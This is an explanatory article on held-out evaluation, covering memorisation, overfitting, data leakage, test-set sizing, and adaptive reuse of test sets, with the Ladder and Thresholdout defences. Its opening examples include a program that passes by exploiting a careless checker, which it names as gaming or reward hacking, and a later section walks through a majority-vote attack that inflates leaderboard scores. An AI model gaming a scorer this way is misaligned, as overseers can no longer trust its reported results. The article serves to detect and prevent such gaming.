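# Detecting memorisation and gaming in learned models with held-out evaluation

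## What a held-out test compares

Held-out evaluation tests a learned model on cases that played no part in producing it. A learned model is anything that an automatic procedure has shaped by trying it on examples, such as a neural network, an evolved program, or a patch written by a software-repair tool. Such a model can score well because it has the intended skill, because it has memorised the answers, or because it exploits a flaw in the scoring. All three can produce high scores on the original examples, so researchers hold back other cases to tell them apart.

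Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles of held-out testing in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). DARPA, the US defence research agency, made it the norm in artificial intelligence from the late 1980s, to check whether the projects it funded were making progress. Researchers who evolve programs were slower to adopt it. In *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues complained that people in their field were still publishing results on the same data used to evolve the programs.

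### Three programs that pass

One small programming task is to print the median, or middle value, of three whole numbers. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) made it a standard problem for evolving programs, with inputs between −100 and 100. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues) tested repair tools on students' buggy attempts at it. Suppose a developer has ten worked examples of the task, and three programs get all ten right.

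The first program sorts the numbers and prints the middle one. The second looks up the input in a table of the ten examples and prints the stored answer, or 0 if the input isn't there. The third prints all three input numbers. It passes because the carelessly written checker accepts any output containing the right answer, and the median is always one of the inputs.

If the developer now draws 1,000 new inputs at random from the same range, the table will almost never contain the one that comes up, because there are 201³ possible inputs, a little over eight million. Printing 0 is right only when the median is 0, about 7 times in 1,000. New cases therefore expose the lookup table but not the third program, which would pass a million of them. To catch that program, the developer needs a different checker that accepts only the right number.

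| Program | Ten training cases | 1,000 new cases, same checker | 1,000 new cases, strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts and prints the middle number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lookup table | 100% | about 0.7% | about 0.7% |
| Prints all three inputs | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A *case* is one input with a way to score the output; evolutionary work calls it a fitness case, machine learning an example or item, and software engineering a test. The *scorer* is whatever turns behaviour into a number. In this example it is the checker, but it may also be a fitness function, a human grader or a reward model (a second model that grades the first). *Training cases* are those whose scores or answers shaped the model. A *validation set* contains cases that developers keep out of training but use to choose among models or decide when to stop training. A *test set* contains cases that they use only to estimate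 the chosen model's performance. For the median task, Helmuth and Spector recommend 100 training cases and 1,000 test cases, and they count a program as successful only if it makes no errors on either set.

*Memorisation* means answering a case correctly because the model has encountered that case, or a near copy, before. The lookup table does only this. *Gaming*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring well by exploiting how performance is measured instead of doing the intended task, as the third program does.

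*Overfitting* is broader than memorisation. A model overfits when it fits features of the particular cases used, so that it scores higher on them than on new ones. Suppose all ten examples happen to list their numbers in ascending order. A program that prints the second number passes all of them without storing anything, but it is correct on only about a third of inputs in random order. Position is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available cases but not in the task as intended. Software engineers use "overfitting" in much the same way. For Smith and colleagues, a patch overfits when it passes the tests that guided its construction but fails independent ones. In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) study the same failure in repairs by language models and call it test overfitting.

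### How training presses on the score

Few developers would write a lookup table on purpose. Programs like the second and third come from automatic procedures that respond only to the score. Two families of these procedures are relevant here.

Evolution by selection starts with a population of random candidates, which in the experiments of Gagné and colleagues was 1,000 programs. The scorer runs each program on the training cases. The procedure then repeatedly draws two programs at random and makes the one with fewer errors a parent. Most offspring come from swapping pieces of code between two parents, some come from a random change to one parent, and some are plain copies. After 100 generations, the procedure returns the program with the best score. It never examines how a program gets its answers. GenProg, one of the repair tools that Smith and colleagues tested, treats patches the same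 way, using a weighted count of passed tests to set the odds that a patch survives into the next round. Such selection can find a high score by luck alone. If 1,024 programs answered ten yes-or-no cases by tossing a coin, on average one of them would get all ten right. Selection would keep that program, which would be right half the time on new cases.

Gradient descent works on a single model of fixed form with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function measures the size of the model's error on a case, and it does so smoothly, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the loss. (A count of right answers jumps from one value to the next, which is why training usually needs the loss as a stand-in.) Calculus gives the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The procedure then moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

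new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version of gradient descent, bases each step on one case or a small batch and goes through the training cases many times. If storing the answer to a case lowers the loss, these steps can move the weights towards storing it. When there is no right answer to compare with, as in reinforcement learning, developers can use similar steps to raise the score directly.

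### The gap in numbers

Write s(f, z) for the score of model f on case z, between 0 and 1. Two averages matter:

average score on the cases used: A(f) = [s(f, z₁) + … + s(f, zₙ)] / n

expected score on new cases: E(f) = mean of s(f, Z), for Z drawn at random from the population of interest

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between them:

G(f) = A(f) − E(f)

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the same gap using errors instead of scores, which reverses the subtraction. It also notes the rearrangement E(f) = A(f) − G(f), which is trivially true but useful because, once training has pushed A(f) to its maximum, any remaining weakness on new cases comes from the gap, G(f).

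E(f) can't be observed directly, so the average score on held-out cases is used to estimate it, with a statistical error that shrinks as the number of cases grows. In practice, then, the gap is the training score minus the held-out score. It is 1 − 0.007 = 0.993 for the lookup table and 0 for the sorting program. It is also 0 for the program that prints all three inputs when the careless checker does the scoring, so a gap of zero is not evidence against gaming.

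A smaller gap between training and test error does not by itself make a model better. The held-out score estimates performance, and the gap helps to explain that score. Gagné and colleagues evolved programs to classify radar signals. Their basic method misclassified 4.1% of training cases and 10.5% of test cases, a gap of 6.4 percentage points. A variant that chose its final program on a validation set and favoured shorter programs misclassified 7.7% and 11.0%. The gap roughly halved, but the programs were no better on new cases.

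### Three assumptions

Anyone who concludes from a held-out score that a model can do a task must assume that the held-out cases did not influence the model, that they come from the population of interest, and that the scorer measures what it is meant to measure.

Test data can influence a model directly, as when the author of the lookup table gets the 1,000 new inputs and their answers and adds them to the table, which then has 1,010 rows and passes everything. Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition for reading a benchmark score as an estimate of expected error is that the evaluation data be independent of the model. The simplest error bounds in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* also assume that the model was chosen independently of the sample, and the argument for them fails once the choice depends on the sample. The influence can also be indirect, as when a developer tries fifty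 models and keeps whichever did best on the test set. It is hard to rule out with language models, because they train on huge crawls of the web and an evaluator often does not know what was in them. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, puts this difficulty at the centre of the current trouble with benchmarks. Careful splitting, limits on reuse and checks for memorised items all help protect this first assumption, that the test data did not influence the model.

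The second assumption, in the standard theory, is that all cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. If the test inputs also list their numbers in ascending order, the program that prints the second number passes them all, and the gap is zero. A random split of one collection makes the held-out cases resemble the training cases, but does not ensure that either set resembles what users will bring. This is the reason to search deliberately for failures and to test under deployment conditions.

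A faulty scorer breaks the third assumption, and holding back cases gives no protection against it because the same checker grades the new ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the wider problem as construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. For example, treating accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a measure of image classification in general requires further argument. The practical defences are hidden tests, second scorers not used in development, and direct searches for exploits.

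### Memorising need not do harm

A neural network can both memorise and learn, unlike a lookup table, which only memorises. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave strong evidence of this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. This left no relationship between images and labels to learn, since a picture of a frog was as likely to be labelled "truck" as anything else. They then trained standard networks on this data without changing the training settings.

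A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on training images with random labels and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. Trained on the true labels, again without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the same network reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. Only the test scores distinguished the two runs. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

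Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct cases of d numbers each. The construction is close to a lookup table. It first projects each input to a single number so that all n cases land at different points on a line. It then places one threshold just below each point and gives each threshold its own hidden unit, which outputs zero until the projected input passes the threshold. From left to right along the line, each case activates exactly one new unit, so one can set that unit's weight to make the current answer right without changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the Inception network had.

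The experiment most relevant to harm is one in which the researchers randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set perfectly, including the wrong labels. Test error rose steadily with the fraction randomised, towards 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. The networks had memorised the wrong labels and still learned the patterns that remained. They probably also mix memorisation and learning when all the labels are true. If a network misclassifies 14% of unseen images but none of its training images, it presumably gets a fair number of the training images right only because it trained on them.

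Classical statistical theory gave no reason to expect good results from models able to fit anything, yet some models fit their training data perfectly and still perform well on new data. This is called *benign interpolation*. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the gap between training and held-out error is a poor guide to harm in such cases. If the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier errs on a share q of new cases, a model that fits every training label has a gap of at least q, however good it is and however much data it trained on. Why interpolation is so often benign remains unsettled. The popular explanation is that training favours simple models among all those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this kind of simplicity is a property of the individual model, and no theorem connects it to performance on new cases.

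Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ran a version of the random-label test on language models. They trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, the models memorised until they reached that capacity, then memorised less of particular passages and learned general patterns instead. Estimates vary with the material. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites 2 bits per weight for facts from invented biographies that each appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times.

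At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, a small fraction of the roughly 7 terabytes of training text that Morris and colleagues report for one such model. A test set needs much less room. MMLU, a popular benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so its answer key takes about 28,000 bits. At the same rate, the key would fit in fewer than 8,000 weights, not counting the weights needed to recognise the questions.

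## Splitting the cases and deciding how many to hold back

A model with billions of weights has room to memorise almost any test set, so an evaluator has to keep the test cases apart from the start. Suppose a clinic has 2,500 chest X-rays with diagnoses, several of them from the same patients, and wants a model that detects pneumonia. The standard procedure has six steps:

1. Define the population, meaning the future cases that the score should describe, such as new patients at this clinic.
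2. Remove duplicates, including near copies such as one image saved at two sizes.
3. Split the remaining cases into training, validation and test sets, and record the random seed so that others can reproduce the split.
4. Fit the candidate models on the training cases alone. This includes any preparation that learns from data, such as rescaling images by their average brightness.
5. Select the candidate with the best validation score.
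6. Run that candidate on the test cases once, and report the score with an interval.

A developer who goes back to step 5 after seeing the test result has turned the test set into a second validation set.

*PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, gives the conventional proportions as 80:20 for training and test, or 64:16:20 for training, validation and test, and notes that there is no consensus on them. Percentages are a poor guide because the precision of a test score depends on the number of test cases, not their share of the data. A fifth of the clinic's images is 500, which is enough for a rough estimate. A fifth of a million images would be 200,000, far more than most purposes need.

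### Random, grouped and time-ordered splits

A random split assigns each case to the training set or the held-out set by chance. It suits cases that are independent of one another and resemble those the model will meet later. The clinic's images are not independent. If one patient's X-rays land on both sides of the split, a model can recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker and repeat the diagnosis from training. A grouped split prevents this by assigning whole patients instead of single images. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends grouped splits whenever rows are correlated by user, device, patient or scenario.

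Which group to hold out depends on the claim being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but had the same patients in its training and test sets. That split would have been fine for a claim about further images from the same patients. They also cite pneumonia models that did well on images from one hospital and badly on images from another. A clinic that plans to sell its model elsewhere should therefore hold out entire hospitals.

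Mistakes of this kind produce no error message. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists some warning signs: unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves, and classes that the model never confuses.

A forecasting model should be trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. A random split would let it learn from next year's data before predicting this year's. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5). On 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, ignoring time inflated AUC by 0.023 on average. It made almost no difference where the data did not drift over time.

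### How a split leaks

In the narrow sense, leakage means that information from held-out cases gets into the model. Kapoor and Narayanan use the word more broadly, for anything in the data or its handling that creates a link between inputs and answers that won't exist in real use. One of their examples is a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it, a problem that no way of splitting the cases would fix.

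Their survey gathered 22 reviews of errors in 17 scientific fields. Leakage appeared in every review and affected 294 papers in total. The running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review on that list found problems in 156 of 171 papers on law. These counts come from areas that somebody chose to examine, so they don't give a rate for science as a whole. They probably miss cases too, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

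Kapoor and Narayanan also re-ran published work on predicting civil wars. Of 12 papers with complete code and data, four had errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Correcting one of them, by Wang, cut the complex model's lead in AUC from 0.14 to 0.01. Wang had wrongly reused a data set in which earlier researchers had filled in the missing values.

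Preprocessing data before splitting it is a common cause of leaks, but the effect varies widely. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran pairs of analyses on eight data sets. The two analyses in each pair were identical except for one deliberate mistake. Roth ran similar comparisons on up to 2,047 data sets.

| Mistake | Average change in AUC, Sharma | Average change in AUC, Roth |
|---|---|---|
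| Rescaling columns using all the data | −0.01 points | 0.0 points |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 points | not tested |
| Choosing features using all the labels | +1.93 points | +1.8 points where features are many relative to rows, otherwise negligible |
| Target encoding using all the labels | +2.42 points | +2.1 points |
| Copying test cases into the training set | +1.52 points | larger for models that fit single cases closely |

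Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. If a developer computes the averages before splitting the data, each test case's own outcome becomes part of its input. With two cases per postcode, that outcome makes up half the average. Sharma used random categories unrelated to the outcome, and the AUC of logistic regression still rose by 5.87 points with about two cases per category and by 0.61 points with fifty.

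Sharma's feature-selection result comes from a deliberately harsh test that added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each data set. The near-zero result for medians doesn't contradict the civil-war corrections, because a more elaborate way of filling gaps that draws on other columns, and perhaps on the outcome, can carry far more information across the split. Both studies used tabular data, so the effect sizes may not carry over to images or text.

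Developers sometimes create near-duplicates themselves. To balance a data set in which one class is rare, they add copies of the rare cases, or blends of several. If they do this before splitting, a test case can closely match one in the training set. Roth found that blends inflated scores as much as plain copies did. Splitting first, and then fitting every step on the training cases only, prevents all these mistakes.

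### How many test cases

If a model gets a share p of n independent test cases right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.16/500) = 0.0179, so the interval is about 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width takes four times as many items.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula usually gives intervals that are much too narrow below a few hundred items. In the extreme case of a model that gets 30 out of 30 right, it gives a standard error of zero, though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get that score about 4% of the time. The number of rare events in the test set can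 also matter more than the total number of items. One of the civil-war papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set containing only 11 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan put its 95% interval at 0.66 to 0.95.

Items that come in groups also carry less information than the same number of independent items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects the standard error for correlation within each group. For DROP, the correction raised it from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the corrected standard error is still too small when there are few groups, as in benchmarks that draw on only two to ten sources. Underestimates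 seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

To plan a test set before knowing the accuracy, one can use Hoeffding's inequality. It holds for independent cases scored between 0 and 1 and a model fixed before anyone looks at them:

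P(|test score − E(f)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here E(f) is again the expected score on new cases. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted risk of a miss, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For a margin of 2 points either way at 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n = 3.689/0.0008, or about 4,600 items. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives 185 items for a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, and 26,492 for 1 point at 99%.

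At an accuracy of 80%, the bell-curve formula requires only about 1,540 items for the same 2 points. Hoeffding's bound requires more because it holds at any sample size and any true accuracy. When the true rate is close to 0 or 1, it requires more items than necessary, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out, so evaluators who study very rare failures use other bounds.

If a developer wants the guarantee to cover 100 models, each model is allowed a failure probability of δ/100. The chance that any of the 100 scores misses by more than ε is then at most δ. The formula becomes n = ln(200/δ)/(2ε²), or about 10,400 items. Covering 100 models instead of one therefore takes only 2.25 times as many items. The guarantee holds provided that the developer fixed all 100 models before seeing any result.

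### Comparing two scores

Two models that take the same test find many of the same items easy or hard, and a paired comparison makes use of this. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right and model B gets 385, a lead of 3 points. Treating the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 2.6 points

and the interval runs from −2.1 to 8.1. The lead could be noise.

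The two models can also be compared item by item. Suppose both are right on 375 items and both are wrong on 90, while A alone is right on 25 and B alone on 10. Each item scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. These scores average 0.03 with a variance of 0.069, so the standard error is √(0.069/500), or 1.2 points. The interval now runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, which excludes zero.

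Miller recommends the paired method wherever possible and gives a formula for the number of questions it needs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7.85 × (variance of the differences)/d² questions. With the variance above and a difference of 3 points, that is roughly 600. Miller's own example has more variable differences and needs 969, and he suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. Asking each question several times also helps when a model's answers vary between attempts, but only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

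All the uncertainty in the generalisation gap comes from the held-out score, because the training score is an average over known cases and has no sampling error. If the model scores 95% in training and 80% on 500 test items, the gap is 15 points, give or take the same 3.5. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) instead uses Hoeffding's inequality for a formal test. With 500 items, the gap would have to exceed about 6.1 points to be significant at the 5% level.

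Sometimes both scores are samples, for example when a developer compares an old test set with a newly written one. The items differ, so they can't be paired, and the sampling error in each score adds to the uncertainty in the difference. If a model scores 80% on 500 old items and 76% on 500 new ones, the drop is 4 points with a margin of error of 5.1 points, which is compatible with no drop.

### The best of many scores

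Suppose a developer tries 20 models that would each get exactly 80% of new cases right. On 500 validation cases, their scores scatter around 80% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 83.3%. The extra 3.3 points are luck and won't carry over to new cases. In practice this upward bias is smaller because the models are scored on the same cases, which makes their scores correlated. It is still a reason to report the winner's test score instead of its validation score.

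Varying the random seed nearly isolates the effect, because it changes only the chance element in training. Roth trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and compared the best AUC over several seeds with the average. The best was 1.2 points higher with five seeds and 2.6 points higher with 100. Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score added 4.0 points compared with picking one at random, but part of that gain reflects models that really were better.

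### Cross-validation

Many fields don't have 500 cases to spare. Researchers dealt with this problem long before machine learning. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces random division of a sample back to a 1931 study of education by Larson. He also quotes the statisticians Mosteller and Tukey, who proposed testing on each case in turn after fitting to all the others, a method that "squeezes the data almost dry". The common version today is *k-fold cross-validation*:

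1. Divide the cases at random into k equal parts, called folds, usually five or ten. Keep groups such as patients whole.
2. Set one fold aside, fit a model on the rest, and score it on the fold set aside.
3. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
4. Average the k scores.

In k-fold cross-validation, every case is used for both training and testing, but never for both with the same model. The developer then discards the k models and fits a final one on all the data. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that the average error therefore describes the training procedure rather than the final model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a version of this for ordinary linear regression, where cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same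 population.

Stone's contribution was to separate choosing a model from assessing it. A developer who runs cross-validation for many settings and reports the best average has the same problem as the one with 20 models. Stone's answer was a "two-deep" analysis, now called *nested cross-validation*. With five folds at each level and ten candidate settings, it goes like this:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
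2. On the other four-fifths of the data, run a complete five-fold cross-validation for each of the ten settings, and pick the best.
3. Refit with that setting on the whole four-fifths, and score the result on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds, and average the five scores.

This takes 255 fits instead of 50. The winning setting may differ between outer folds, which is acceptable because the average assesses the whole procedure, including selection. Results also depend on how the cases happen to be split into folds. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2014) repeats the nested procedure 50 times and reports the lowest and highest error along with the mean.

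Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how much the extra layer matters. They generated data sets of 40 samples in two equal classes, with 6,000 random features unrelated to the class, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by ordinary cross-validation. The best setting had an estimated error below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets for one kind and in 38% for the other. Nested cross-validation gave estimates very close to the error on independent data.

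The usual confidence interval for a cross-validated score tends to be too narrow. It divides the spread of the k scores by √k, as if the folds were independent, but in five-fold cross-validation any two training sets share three-quarters of their cases. Roth checked nominal 95% intervals against scores on a separate half of each data set, and only 55% of them contained the separate score. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the separate score is noisy too. If it was about as noisy as the cross-validated score, even perfect intervals would have contained it only about 83% of the time. Without the division by √k, about 87% of the intervals contained the separate score.

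### How benchmark builders choose their items

All these intervals assume that the items, or at least the groups they come in, are drawn at random from the population. This is seldom true of language-model benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used no other method. Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is readily available, was the sole method for 12.3% and part of the method for another 27.0%. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the benchmarks.

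The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

More than half of the benchmarks used targeted sampling at least in part, picking items deliberately to cover a range of tasks. This can be sensible, but the average score then describes the builder's mix of items, and the standard error doesn't measure how far that mix is from the tasks users bring. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score, even with a narrow confidence interval, does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

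## How repeated use makes a test set unreliable

The guarantee for scoring 100 models on one test set holds only if the developer chooses all of them before testing any, but developers usually look at a test score, change something and test again. Choosing the next model based on earlier results from the same test set is called *adaptive reuse*, and it can inflate scores even if no test case enters the training data.

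### Why the bound for fixed models fails

If 100 models are fixed before they are tested on 1,000 cases, we can be 95% confident that every score is within 6.4 percentage points of its true value. This follows from applying Hoeffding's bound to each model and adding up the chances of a larger error.

If the developer then uses the first 100 scores to build one more model, the bound no longer applies to that model, because it depends on the test labels through those scores (Blum and Hardt, *The Ladder*, 2015). Different test labels would have produced different scores, and so a different final model. A valid sum has to include every model the developer might have ended up with. If each of the 100 scores settles one yes-or-no decision, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ such models, and the guaranteed margin grows from 6.4 points to 19 points.

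### A high score from random guesses

The wider margin is not just mathematical caution. Take a competition with 1,000 yes-or-no test questions, whose organiser reports the score of every submission. An entrant who knows nothing about the task can do the following:

1. Submit 100 lists of random answers and note the scores.
2. Flip every answer in each list that scored below half.
3. For each question, take the majority vote of the 100 lists, tossing a coin for ties.
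4. Submit the result.

The vote scores about 60% on the test set. On new questions it is right half the time.

The arithmetic takes four steps. First, the score of a random list has a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 1.58 points for n = 1,000. The average distance of a bell curve from its centre is 0.80 standard errors, so after the flips a typical list scores above half by

a = 0.80 × 1/(2√n) = 0.40/√n, or 1.26 points

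Second, on any one question each list is now right with probability ½ + a. Out of k lists, the expected number of correct votes exceeds half by ka, while the standard deviation of that number is about √k/2. Third, dividing one by the other gives the lead in standard deviations:

ka/(√k/2) = 2a√k = 0.80√(k/n)

With 100 lists and 1,000 questions, the lead is 0.25 standard deviations. About 60% of a bell curve centred that far above the halfway line lies above the line. For small leads, the excess over half is about 0.32√(k/n), where k is the number of lists and n is the number of questions.

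| Random submissions, 1,000 questions | Best single score, on average | Majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Picking the best of many fixed submissions raises the test score only a little, because the gain from luck grows with the square root of the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. Using the scores to decide how to combine the submissions raises it much more.

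Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them, and they prove that its bias also grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). They tried it on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the public score. The public score rose steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near half. Reporting fewer digits doesn't help much, because the attack works as long as the scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,000 labels. Kaggle, which hosts many such competitions, rounded to 0.00001.

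An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 features that were pure noise. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and wasn't tiny in either. A simple classifier built from the 500 strongest scored over 63% on each set, though its true accuracy was 50%. The generalisation gap didn't reveal the overfitting because the analyst had used both sets to choose the features.

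### Two ways to ration the feedback

The simplest defence is to withhold results on a second test set until the end. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises organisers of repeated benchmark rounds to keep several test sets and turn each one into a validation set after its round. This uses up data. Two algorithms are designed to make a single set stay reliable for longer by releasing less information about it.

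Blum and Hardt's is the *Ladder*, designed for competitions:

1. Choose a margin η, for example 2 points.
2. Score the first submission, round the score to the nearest multiple of η, and report it as the best so far.
3. Score each later submission. If it beats the best so far by more than η, round its score in the same way, and report it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

An entrant who submits random lists now learns almost nothing from most of them. Even without a margin, only about five of 100 random scores, including the first, would set a new record, so the entrant would have very few lists to combine by vote.

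The guarantee follows from the same counting argument that invalidated the original bound. The reported score can rise only about 1/η times, so far fewer histories of feedback are possible, and they can lead to far fewer models. With a suitable margin, the reported best score matches the true accuracy of the best submission so far to within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The error therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of the square root of that number.

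In return, entrants get no score for a submission that fails to beat the best by the margin, even if it is a real improvement. The guarantee deliberately covers only the best submission, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The guarantee is also weak in the worst case. For 100 submissions at 95% confidence, the theorem allows an error of about 33 points with 1,000 test cases and 7 points with 100,000.

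The Ladder did better than that in experiments. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin by a paired comparison with the previous best submission. Under a voting attack adapted to the Ladder, the error in the reported score was no larger than luck among random submissions would explain. They also used the Ladder to re-score 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the top ten changed by only a few places. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly indicates that the Ladder does no harm.

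*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. If an entrant opens several accounts, each with its own ladder, the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, *Thresholdout*, suits an analyst who has a training set and wants to check many ideas against one held-out set. The analyst never sees the held-out cases, only the algorithm's answers:

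1. Choose a threshold T, for example 4 points, and a budget B.
2. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than T plus a little random noise, answer with the training average.
4. Otherwise, answer with the held-out average plus noise, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop when the budget runs out.

When the training and held-out sets agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. When they disagree, added noise hides the contribution of any single held-out case. This technique comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without exposing individuals. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the algorithm has used up its budget, which is the number of times it can detect the analyst overfitting.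 The required number of held-out cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but it grows faster with the budget.

In the noise-feature simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. These runs used less cautious settings than the theorem requires. With the theorem's constants, about 14 million held-out cases would be needed for 100 queries with a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten.

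Thresholdout is also awkward to use with large neural networks. A network that has memorised its training set scores 100% there, so the gap between its training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold on almost every query and use up budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate need not come from the training set. It could come from a separate validation set, but that would require more data.

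### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for about a decade without using the Ladder or Thresholdout. If adaptive reuse did as much damage as theory allows, much of the reported progress might have been false. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for both datasets with the original procedures.

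For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period and hired online workers to pick those that showed the named object. They then ran existing models on the old and new images.

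| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 to 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 to 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 to 31 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 to 3 |
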